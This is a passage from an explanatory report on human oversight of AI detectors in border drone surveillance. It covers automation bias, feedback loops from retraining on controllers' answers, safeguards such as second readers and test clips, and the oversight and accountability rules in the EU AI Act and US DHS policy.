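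Even careless controllers give some useful answers. In the weekly example, the careless controller rejects 80 harmless tracks and 2 real targets, so 98 percent of the rejections are correct, compared with 26 percent of the confirmations. An agency could therefore learn much more safely from rejections than from confirmations, as long as it watches for the system drifting toward raising no alerts. Even the distrustful controller's rejections are 91 percent correct, although they include 18 real targets a week.

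*A YOLO-Based Semi-Automated Labeling Approach to Improve Fault Detection Efficiency* (2025) measured a gain on railway videos. A detector trained on 100 manually labeled images had an F1 score of 0.81. Adding 300 images with machine-assisted labels raised it to 0.87, compared with 0.89 for a detector trained on 400 manually labeled images. Labeling took about half as long. The comparison with manual work is uncertain, because the paper also reports a score of only 0.71 for a model without assisted labeling and suggests that human labeling errors may have contributed. The paper doesn't measure how many fewer false alerts a surveillance crew would receive.

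Better average performance can hide a growing bias. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) simulates a model that retrains on new human labels and its own earlier predictions. The model's accuracy improved because it had more data, but its bias also increased. A border detector could likewise get better at finding people overall while becoming more likely to label one kind of harmless person a threat.

Learning from a controller's answers can also remove only the mistakes that the controller already catches. If the software learns to reproduce the careful controller's answers perfectly, it raises only the 103 alerts that this controller would have confirmed, of which 43 are real and 60 false. The controller confirms them all, so measured precision reaches 100 percent, while true precision is 42 percent. Agents still make the same 60 unnecessary trips. But with 103 alerts a week instead of 244, the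 controller can spend more than twice as long on each, and might use that time to catch some of the 60 false ones.

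## Ways to keep the controller independent and the learning in check

Other fields have dealt with these problems for longer than border agencies have. Airports mix recorded images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags, and researchers have measured how well this works. The evidence for independent judgment and second readers comes mostly from medicine and online experiments. The case for the methods for keeping the learning in check rests mainly on arithmetic and ordinary engineering practice, so a border agency would have to test them itself.

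### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Controllers who decide for themselves before seeing the AI's results should be harder to mislead. Some radiologists already work this way. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, radiologists can read an image without the AI and then check their reading against its results, see the results while reading, or review only the places the AI has selected. A border controller who sees only alerts is working in the third way.

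*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment in which trainee teachers who judged first were less likely to repeat a misleading recommendation. The West Point cadets also answered before seeing any advice, but all of them did, so Kahn and colleagues can't show how much it helped.

An experiment on matching faces, which is closer to border work, was less encouraging. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 86 people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. Participants either saw the AI's answer from the start, or answered first and saw it only if it contradicted theirs. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. Participants who answered first kept a right answer 84 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted them, but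 also kept a wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right.

Answering first also left shared mistakes uncorrected. In a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake, so they saw no contradiction. When participants answered first, their final answers matched the AI's wrong ones in about 38 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent when they saw the AI's answer from the start. These percentages are rough because each person faced only three wrong AI answers per condition.

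Judging first may help even less with threat labels. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three ways of making them think before accepting AI advice failed to reduce bias. The participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, which is closer to deciding who is a threat than to comparing two faces.

Border drones pose an extra difficulty because a controller who opens an alert knows that the software found something, even if the screen hides the box and the score. To hide this, the agency would have to mix in tracks that raised no alert and mark the object in every clip the same way. If it added 488 such tracks to the 244 weekly alerts, only a third of the clips would be alerts. But the queue would be three times as long, and only 6 percent of the clips would show real targets, down from 18 percent.

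The rest of the screen has to be neutral too. In a mammography program described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag in their worklist before opening an examination. Some chose their viewing software based on the tag, so the researchers had to change their analysis.

Controllers might also resent the extra step. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research in which people often found the most effective measures against over-reliance frustrating. A less burdensome option is to hide the software's output for a random tenth of the clips in such a mixed queue. This does little to reduce over-reliance in the other nine tenths, but over a few months the agency could compare how often controllers confirm alerts with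 and without the display. A large difference would show that the display influences their decisions.

### A second reader

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) simulates a scheme in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second person makes the decision. The simulation recombined over 41,000 existing judgments from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The scheme was more accurate than ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed the second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases.

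But when the AI was wrong, the scheme did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. This mattered little in these datasets, where the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but in the weekly example only 18 percent of alerts are right. Since the software has already marked every alert as a target, the scheme would confirm an alert as soon as either person agreed with the software. An agency could instead require both people to agree. The table assumes that each person is as good as the careful controller and that they err independently.

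| Rule | Second readings | True confirmations | False confirmations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One controller decides | 0 | 43 | 60 | 42% |
| Both must confirm | 103 | 41 | 18 | 69% |
| Either can confirm | 142 | 45 | 101 | 31% |

Requiring both readers to confirm a target suits enforcement. Each week it prevents 42 false confirmations but misses about 2 real targets, and the second reader has about 15 clips a day to check. In rescue, a miss is much worse, so it is better to let either reader confirm a target.

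The figure of 18 false confirmations is optimistic, because a clip that fools one controller will often fool another. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye screening, similarly notes that further review can correct AI errors only if the human readers don't share them. At a minimum, the second controller should not see the software's box or the first controller's answer.

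### Easier rejections and a way to express doubt

Beck and colleagues found that people reject fewer suggestions when rejecting takes extra work, so confirming and rejecting a target should each take one click. If developers want reasons or corrected boxes for training, they can ask for them after a random tenth of all answers, whether confirmations or rejections, though they would get fewer detailed labels. Beck and colleagues didn't test this remedy, but it is easy enough to adopt without waiting for a trial.

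A "cannot tell" button would keep guesses out of the log. But the detector can learn the most from the hardest images, so a second reader or another pass by the drone has to settle the ones the controller cannot identify. The button would not catch mistakes that controllers make confidently. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. To find such mistakes, a border agency has to test controllers on clips whose answers it already knows.

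### Test images in the feed

Airports do this with threat image projection. The system inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into 1 to 4 percent of the images of real bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether it was a test.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed 1.2 million such tests taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with results from covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 50 percent better odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found a smaller share of the real items (79 percent) than of the projected ones, so the scores overstate how well they would do against a real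 smuggler.

About 100 tests per screener were enough for rough comparisons, as long as the tests weren't too easy. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need a more reliable score, which took 214 tests on average. The images also have to look real. Buser and colleagues report that screeners found about a third of the sampled images unrealistic in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

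The airport system inserts only threats, so it measures only misses. Border controllers face many more false alerts than real ones, so their tests should also include old alerts that turned out to be cattle or ranch workers. Otherwise a controller who confirmed everything would get a perfect score. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend combining both kinds of error in a standard measure of how well someone tells two things apart:

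d′ = z(share of true alerts accepted) − z(share of false alerts accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 95 percent becomes 1.64. The careful controller, who accepts 95 percent of true alerts and 30 percent of false ones, has a d′ of 2.17. The careless one has 1.39 and the distrustful one 1.53. When the careful controller became distrustful, precision rose but d′ fell, which means the controller had become worse at telling targets from cattle.

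With 100 real and 100 harmless test clips, d′ has a standard error of about 0.25, which is just enough to tell the careful controller from the careless one. A controller who works five eight-hour shifts a week answers about 58 of that week's 244 alerts. At ten tests a week, the controller would need 20 weeks to get through the 200 clips. The system would have to reveal each test before anyone sent agents out. In quiet seasons, the tests would also help by making targets less rare.

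Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in projected images may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that there was no test. They therefore want airports to keep covert tests. The border equivalent of a covert test is having a person walk a known route under the drone, which tests the software and the controller together.

### Training and practice

Controllers could learn from a collection of their own software's failures, such as warm rocks it mistook for people at dusk and people it missed under trees, though it is unclear how much this would help. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians did. But in the same study, people who knew more about AI were not measurably better at resisting wrong advice, so general lessons about AI may achieve little. Gan and Gan cite research in which training and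 instructions failed to prevent automation bias, even among experts. That is also a reason to doubt the approach of the EU's AI Act, which asks providers to make awareness of the bias possible (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Practice on real failures, with immediate feedback, seems more promising than a warning, but it needs a trial.

Controllers also need to practice without the software. Gan and Gan modeled an organization that cuts back on practice as its automated checker improves. With the best checker, the organization caught 99 percent of errors instead of 87. When that checker failed, its staff caught only 21.5 percent, compared with 75 percent for an organization with a weaker checker. These results are simulated, but nuclear regulators already guard against the problem. Reactor operators in the United States must work at least seven 8-hour or five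 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep an active license. Gan and Gan suggest similar minimums for people who check automated systems, along with regular tests without the machine.

### Shorter watches and fewer alerts

The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners rotated among four positions. A similar limit could suit a controller who watches live drone video, if the station has other work for them to rotate to. It makes less sense for a controller who gets an alert every 41 minutes.

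For people who answer alerts, the agency can limit how often a new alert arrives while they are still checking another. Suppose a careful look takes two minutes and alerts arrive at random, 15 an hour on average. The chance that another arrives before the controller has finished is 1 − e^(−15 × 2/60), or 39 percent. At three alerts an hour, it is about 10 percent. If the agency accepts that level, one controller could supervise two groups of drones like the one in the weekly example, which produces about 1.5 alerts an hour. Real alerts come in bursts, for instance when a family splits up, so the agency should test the limit on its own records.

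### Checking the tracks that raised no alert

None of these measures finds the 5 real targets a week that raise no alert, which is the selective-labels problem. Finding them requires someone to review tracks the software did not flag. A random 5 percent of the 9,756 tracks is 488 a week, and this sample would include one missed target every four weeks on average. At a minute per track, the review would take about eight hours a week, or 33 hours for each missed target found.

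A year of this work produces a useful estimate of how many targets the software misses. The reviewers find about 13 missed targets, and each stands for 20, so the estimate is 260, with a standard error of about 70. Combined with the year's 2,340 true alerts, this puts the software's recall between roughly 85 and 95 percent.

Reviewers can find more missed targets by concentrating on tracks that almost raised an alert. Suppose 500 of the ignored tracks scored just below the threshold and include 3 of the 5 missed targets. If reviewers check half of these and 2.5 percent of the rest, they look at 481 tracks. On average, they find 1.5 missed targets a week near the threshold and 0.05 elsewhere. The total is six times as many as before for the same work.

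The agency has to weight each of these finds by the inverse of the probability that reviewers would sample it. A target near the threshold had a probability of 0.5, so it counts as 1/0.5 = 2, while a target elsewhere had a probability of 0.025 and counts as 1/0.025 = 40. Reviewers find an average of 1.5 missed targets a week near the threshold and 0.05 elsewhere, so the average estimate is 1.5 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 5, which is correct. Multiplying all the finds by 20 would instead give about 31.

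| Share of tracks reviewed | Tracks a week | Missed targets found a year | Standard error of the yearly estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all | 488 | 13 | 70 |
| 50% near the threshold, 2.5% elsewhere | 481 | 81 | 65 |
| 20% near the threshold, 4% elsewhere | 470 | 35 | 56 |

Sampling heavily near the threshold finds by far the most examples for retraining, but it barely improves the recall estimate, because a few rare finds elsewhere count for 40 each. Milder sampling near the threshold is better for measuring recall. Every track needs some chance of selection, because reviewers who never looked far below the threshold would never find a person lying still under a tree whom the software had scored as a rock.

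Reviewers' mistakes can far outnumber real finds. If they mistake 1 percent of harmless tracks for people, the 5 percent sample produces about five false finds a week, compared with one real find a month. Multiplying by 20 to estimate the total would turn these false finds into nearly 100 missed targets a week, so a second person has to check every find. The sample also can't include people the detector did not detect, because they have no track. To find them, reviewers need to watch random stretches of the original video.

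### A clean test set and a fuller log

To test the software, the agency needs footage labeled by people who never saw its output. Otherwise the labels will be biased in the software's favor, as they were for GPT-4 in the study by Schroeder and colleagues. The footage should cover different seasons, hours and sectors. Two people should label it separately, and developers should never train on it. Since real crossings are rare, staging them is the cheapest way to get footage whose correct labels are certain. With 100 staged walkers and a recall of 90 percent, the standard error of the recall estimate is 3 percentage points. The agency still needs unstaged footage to count false alerts.

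The labelers should not be the controllers the agency is evaluating. In the eye-screening study, the participating readers' own first labels contributed to the reference standard, which can make readers appear more accurate than they are.

For every answer, the log should record the clip, the box, the score, any recommendation, the software version, and whether the controller answered before or after seeing the software's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's results. Some changed their classification because the AI had flagged something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. If the log holds only the final answer, developers can't tell these cases apart. With a fuller log, they could train the software mainly on answers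 that controllers gave independently. However, the agency would have to keep more footage of people for longer.

### Releasing and withdrawing versions

If the software updates continuously, a test result may already be out of date when it arrives. The agency can instead release numbered versions that stay fixed until the next release. The simulation by Adam and colleagues gives little reason to avoid frequent updates if developers keep the old data, so the main benefit of fixed versions is that people can test and compare them. But a harmless object, such as a warm rock, will keep raising alerts until the next release unless a supervisor can mute that spot for a few weeks.

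Before a release, the new version can run silently beside the old one, processing the same video while controllers see only the old version's alerts. Reviewers can compare how many real targets each version finds by checking only the tracks on which the two disagree, because the others add equally to both totals. Suppose that in one week the new version drops 60 of the old alerts and adds 30. If reviewers find 6 real targets among the dropped alerts and 2 among the added ones, the new version found 4 fewer real targets that week. The log alone would show only 30 fewer alerts. The silent run requires computing power and time to review the 90 clips. Reviewers shouldn't know which version flagged which clip.

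If a released version performs badly, the agency can return to the old one if it has kept the network's settings, the threshold and the training data. The answers that controllers gave while the faulty version was running will still be on record, so developers need the version numbers in the log to find them and keep them out of the next round of training. The agency should also retest the old version periodically, because even an unchanged detector can perform worse when the season or landscape changes.

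### Flights assigned by chance

Random flights keep the patrol loop from leaving a sector unwatched. In the earlier example of two sectors with 100 crossings a week each, suppose the agency splits a random 10 percent of its flights evenly between the sectors and sends the rest to the first. Drones then watch the first sector 95 percent of the time and the second 5 percent, and detect 95 people in the first and 5 in the second. Dividing each count by the sector's coverage, as with the sampled tracks, gives 100 crossings in each.

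A single week's estimate for the second sector has a standard error of about 44 crossings. Averaging over 16 weeks reduces this to 11, which is enough to show that the sector is far from empty. The random flights do not reduce total detections in this example, because the drones lose 5 in the first sector and gain 5 in the second. If nobody crossed in the second sector, the agency would give up 5 of its 100 weekly detections to find that out.

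The flight times have to be random as well, or people will learn when to wait. Even then, anyone who hears a drone and hides will be missing from the estimate. Random flights also film residents in places where the agency has no particular reason to look. The agency could reduce that intrusion by deleting the footage as soon as someone has counted the crossings.

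## What the law requires of human oversight, and who answers for an error

A border agency could adopt most of these safeguards without a change in the law, but so far few laws require it to. The European Union's 2024 AI Act comes closest. It sets duties according to how risky a use of AI is, and it mentions both automation bias and feedback loops. In the United States, the requirements come from a White House memo, and each department decides which of its systems they apply to.

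### Which border systems the AI Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk because of their effect on people's rights. Two of its entries on migration and border control fit drones. The first covers software for "detecting, recognising or identifying natural persons", except for checks of travel documents. The second covers software that assesses the risk posed by someone who has entered a member state or intends to, such as a security risk or a risk of irregular migration. A detector that only draws a box around a person therefore counts as high-risk, even if it doesn't establish who the person is. Software that labels the person a threat would usually fall under the second entry as well.

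Software that reports only vehicles or boats appears to fall outside the first entry, because neither is a natural person. This distinction is hard to apply at sea, where a detector that reports a rubber boat also detects people if it counts those on board.

A vendor could also claim the exemption in Article 6 for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a "preparatory task" for a human assessment. It might argue that an alert only prepares the controller's decision. This is unconvincing for software that selects 244 of 10,000 tracks, as in the weekly example, because nobody assesses the other 9,756. The vendor would have to document its reasoning, and the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

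The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not apply to NATO's planned drones on the eastern flank. Greece's REACTION project may be only partly exempt, because it expects to extend its technology to the drones of both the security forces and the armed forces. The armed forces' drones could be exempt, but a border police unit that used the same software to look for migrants would have to comply. A government might still claim that its border surveillance is a matter of national security, and a court would then have to decide whether it is.

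None of the high-risk duties applies to border drones yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on July 27. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for Annex III systems as December 2, 2027. The law firm Cobalt lists border control among the postponed uses and says the technical standards and the European Commission's guidelines are still being prepared.

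The Act as adopted in 2024 gives older systems more time. A system already on the market when the high-risk rules start has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that buys its drones in 2027 might therefore use them for more than two years before the oversight rules apply.

### What Article 14 asks for

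The Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the border agency. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The controller must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. The design must also enable the controller "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

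Article 14 sets no minimum time per alert and no maximum error rate. The careless controller, who accepts 60 percent of false alerts, could still have every ability the article lists.

Remote biometric identification software recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing their faces with a database. Under the article, the agency may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A drone that reports "a person" without identifying anyone doesn't trigger this rule. A drone that recognizes faces might also be exempt, because the rule can be lifted for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only where EU or national law provides that it would be disproportionate.

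The Act thus requires a second person to confirm who someone is, but not whether they are a threat. In the weekly example, requiring two controllers to agree cut false confirmations from 60 to 18 at best, so an agency may have good reason to use a second controller even where the Act doesn't require one. Where the Act does require a second person, the word "separately" doesn't clearly oblige the agency to hide the first person's answer from the second.

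### Whether anyone could enforce the awareness duty

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so an authority would probably try to show instead that bias had occurred. One wrong decision rarely proves bias. Proof usually takes many decisions, and re-enacting them as an experiment afterward would be slow and expensive. Proof also requires a correct answer to compare the decisions with, and the provider, the employer and a court may disagree about, for example, whether a hiring decision was fair. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier see expert testimony as the only viable method. An expert could examine the warnings that overseers received, or look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions.

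Laux and Ruschemeier also criticize where the Act places the duty to make controllers aware of automation bias. The awareness clause binds the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions. The agency controls the workload and the working environment, which also contribute to the bias, yet Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. They read Article 26 together with the awareness clause, so that the agency must also make its controllers aware. This reading is plausible, but the duty is so vague that an agency could claim to have met it with a one-hour slide presentation.

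The wording of Article 14 supports their doubts. A provider has to enable awareness, which a warning on the login screen arguably does. Laux and Ruschemeier answer that the article requires effective oversight, so a warning that changes nothing is not enough. Their reading better fits the article as a whole. A vendor's lawyer could reply that the design only has to make effective oversight possible, and that the rest is up to the agency.

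They are too pessimistic about proof in the case of border drones. Proof requires many decisions, and a controller who answers dozens of alerts a week soon makes them. Whether a track is a person or a cow doesn't depend on anyone's view of fairness, and testers can be sure of the answer if they stage the crossing. If the agency hides the software's output for a random tenth of the clips, it can measure how much that output influences controllers' decisions without re-enacting anything. The objection still holds for threat labels, however, because an agency and a court may well disagree about what a threat is.

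The Act's main weakness is that Article 14 doesn't require anyone to collect this evidence. A provider could fill the gap by including regular blind tests in its instructions for use, which agencies have to follow. But it has little reason to prescribe a test that might make its product look bad and embarrass its customer. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, and those standards would be a good place to require such tests.

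They also point out that the Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Providers might therefore encourage overseers to reject the system's output too often, which would be dangerous when the person on the screen needs rescue.

### Systems that keep learning

Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This covers a detector that retrains on confirmations of its own false alerts, and software that learns to send drones back to where they last found people. If human planners send the drones back instead, the same feedback loop can develop, but the clause probably doesn't cover it.

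It is also unclear whether the clause covers software that a vendor retrains and releases in numbered versions. These versions don't learn while agents use them, but their training data still includes the controllers' mistakes.

A change that a system learns in use can require a new assessment. A high-risk system must be checked against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, and providers of border detectors that don't identify people do this themselves. They must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or any change to the system's purpose. Under Article 43, learned changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

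Suppose a vendor's documentation states that the detector will retrain every month and keep its precision above 50 percent. If the vendor measures precision from the careless controller's answers, it gets 66 percent when the true figure is 18 percent, so every update would seem to stay within the plan. The rule therefore works only if the vendor checks the planned limits on a clean test set. By contrast, if a person detector began to label some people "suspicious", its purpose would change, and the provider would need a new assessment. An agency that makes a substantial modification itself takes on the provider's duties.

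### Ethics reviews of research projects

The Act also exempts research and development before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. EU-funded research projects instead go through ethics reviews, in which experts can set conditions for funding. Outsiders may struggle to find out what the experts asked for and whether the project partners complied.

In March 2019 Patrick Breyer, who entered the European Parliament later that year, sued the Research Executive Agency for documents from iBorderCtrl, a project that tested a lie detector for travelers. In 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal but let it withhold information about the project's own tools, in order to protect the partners' commercial interests. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023. As a result, the public can read general discussion of a technology's ethics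 but learns much less about how the partners dealt with their own system's problems.

The same agency blacked out the details of ROBORDER's demonstrations. Those details would help in judging the human role, because a promise of supervision means little unless readers know how many robots each operator supervised and how much time the operator had to intervene.

### "High-impact" AI in the United States

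The current US rules, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, define AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists the requirements for such systems, which include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. Agencies had to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply by April 3, 2026.

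The rules presume that many law enforcement uses are high-impact, but officials can exempt a use from the requirements by deciding that it doesn't meet the definition. In its January 2026 AI inventory, DHS labeled 49 of 238 uses "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact", according to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*. It classified another 55 as high-impact and 134 as not. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counts 86 law enforcement uses, including 49 at CBP, and 35 of the 86 are high-impact. For most of the uses it exempted, DHS argues that the software only supports a decision, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

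DHS has used similar reasoning for border detectors, exempting one in its 2024 inventory because an agent reviews the output. In February 2026, The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* still described a policy of exempting the towers because they only detect. Nextgov and FedScoop don't report which category the January inventory assigns to the towers. In the EU, by contrast, detecting a person at the border is enough to make a system high-risk.

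The DHS argument is weak even on the American definition. Just Security points out that under the 2024 version, "a principal basis" need only be an important factor in a decision, not the main one. In the weekly example, no agent would go out without an alert. The alert multiplies the odds that a track is a real target by 45, while the careful controller's confirmation multiplies them by about 3.

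CBP's software may also do more than detect. According to GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024), the agency told auditors that it uses anomaly detection to "automate threat recognition" in video. DHS also classified a pure detection tool, the Coast Guard's FLIR 280 HD, as high-impact until the Coast Guard retired the tool in 2026. It was used to look for people in distress in the water. DHS presumably chose the label because a missed swimmer can die, but a migrant whom a tower misses in the desert can die too.

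A high-impact label would bring real obligations, but they may protect people less than they seem to. Testing and monitoring could reveal how often controllers confirm false alerts, but the listed requirements don't set a maximum rate for these errors. The right to appeal is of little use to a farm worker who never learns that agents came because of an alert.

The public can't always check the exemptions either. When DHS revised its inventory in July 2026, CBP downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier list of safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, complained to FedScoop that agencies explain least the decision that most needs explaining. Agencies have an incentive to lower a system's classification, because they then have less to publish about it.

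### Privacy rules for the towers

GAO examined whether DHS agencies' staff policies for each surveillance technology included six privacy protections: limits on collecting, using, sharing and keeping data, as well as data security and checks on compliance. Most policies lacked at least one. CBP's policy for openly worn body cameras covered all six, and its policy for cameras on poles covered none.

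According to EFF, which reproduced the GAO auditors' chart, CBP's policies addressed none of the six protections for surveillance towers, tethered balloons or ground sensors, the same result as for pole cameras. The test was lenient, since GAO gave credit to any policy that discussed a protection "to any degree". The agents' instructions for the towers therefore didn't cover what images they may keep or share, though this doesn't prove that agents misuse the images.

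CBP replied that it covers privacy in its public impact assessments, which employees can also read. GAO found this inadequate because public assessments may leave out sensitive details, don't always name the systems they cover, and sometimes combine several technologies. An agent may therefore not be able to tell which rules apply. CBP agreed to add the privacy protections to its policies and expected to finish by November 2025.

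GAO also recommended that DHS's civil rights office assess surveillance technologies for bias. DHS at first agreed, but in June 2025 it asked GAO to close the recommendation because DHS had sent layoff notices to the office's staff. GAO refused, noting that the law provides for an officer to head that office. GAO lists all five of its recommendations as open.

### Who answers for a wrong confirmation

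If a controller confirms a false alert and armed agents stop a farm worker, an inquiry will probably start with the controller, whose name is in the log beside the confirmation. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that people in such positions often take the blame for failures they could barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, she argues, the nearest human in an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

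One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. An indicator light showed the operators that the system had signaled a valve to close, and they took this to mean that it had closed. The valve was stuck open, and their decisions made the accident worse. A presidential commission criticized those decisions, but also the operators' training and the design of the control room. A border controller who has a few seconds to judge a box, a score of 0.9 and a bright spot of 5 by 3 pixels is in a similar position.

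Defenders of human approval usually argue that a named decision-maker is better than none. If nobody has to approve an alert, the vendor can blame the agency's settings, the agency can blame the software, and a farm worker flagged by mistake gets no answer. A controller who has to justify a confirmation may also look more carefully. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their accuracy.

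In 1975 the US Supreme Court ruled that a roving patrol near the border may stop a car only if it knows specific facts that reasonably justify suspicion. But officers can end up using past alerts to help justify a stop. GAO cites a review in which Chicago's inspector general found that some police officers had justified stops partly by saying that the area was known for frequent alerts from a gunshot-detection system. Border agents could similarly cite a valley's many drone alerts, even if most of them were false.

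Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that such policies can legitimize faulty software because people often can't do the checking the policies expect. Green would require agencies to show in advance that their oversight works. That requirement suits border drones, because an agency can test its controllers on clips with known answers before relying on them.

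Elish's argument is strongest where the controller had no real chance to reach a different answer, and the reply to it is strongest where trained colleagues would have rejected the same alert. A fair inquiry would therefore hold the controller responsible for their judgement of the alert, and the agency responsible for the threshold, the workload and the decision to let agents act on the alert. No controller can be responsible for the five targets a week that never raise an alert. The vendor should be responsible for faults that proper testing would have found.

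### Records that could settle a case

To divide the responsibility in this way, an inquiry needs more than the controller's name and answer.

| Question | Record that could answer it | Who may have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Was the mistake visible? | The clip and the screen as the controller saw them | Vendor and agency |
| Was there time to look? | When the alert arrived, when the controller answered, and how many others were waiting | Whoever planned the shift |
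| Would colleagues have done the same? | Their answers to the same clip | The controller, if nearly all of them rejected it |
| Had the software changed? | Version, threshold and training data | Whoever approved the release |
| Why did the agents make the stop? | Their messages and written account | The agents |

How the controller's colleagues judge the same clip is the most useful evidence about the controller, but only if the test is fair. They should see the clip among ordinary ones, with the same display and time limit, and without knowing that it led to a complaint. If eight out of ten also confirm the alert, the display or the image is a better explanation for the error than one person's carelessness. This could happen often, since a wrong marker can lead most people to make the same mistake.

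The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and agencies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act explicitly requires the logs of remote biometric identification systems to identify the people who checked a result, but it has no such explicit requirement for other high-risk systems. The log of a system that detects people without identifying them could perhaps omit who confirmed an alert.

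CBP may delete its records much sooner, since it typically keeps footage for only 30 days. A privacy document on its autonomous towers also suggests a 30-day limit for images, according to EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* (2026). But the same document states that data for training the software "should not be deleted". A farm worker who complained after two months might find that CBP had kept the image as a training example but deleted the video showing what the controller could see.
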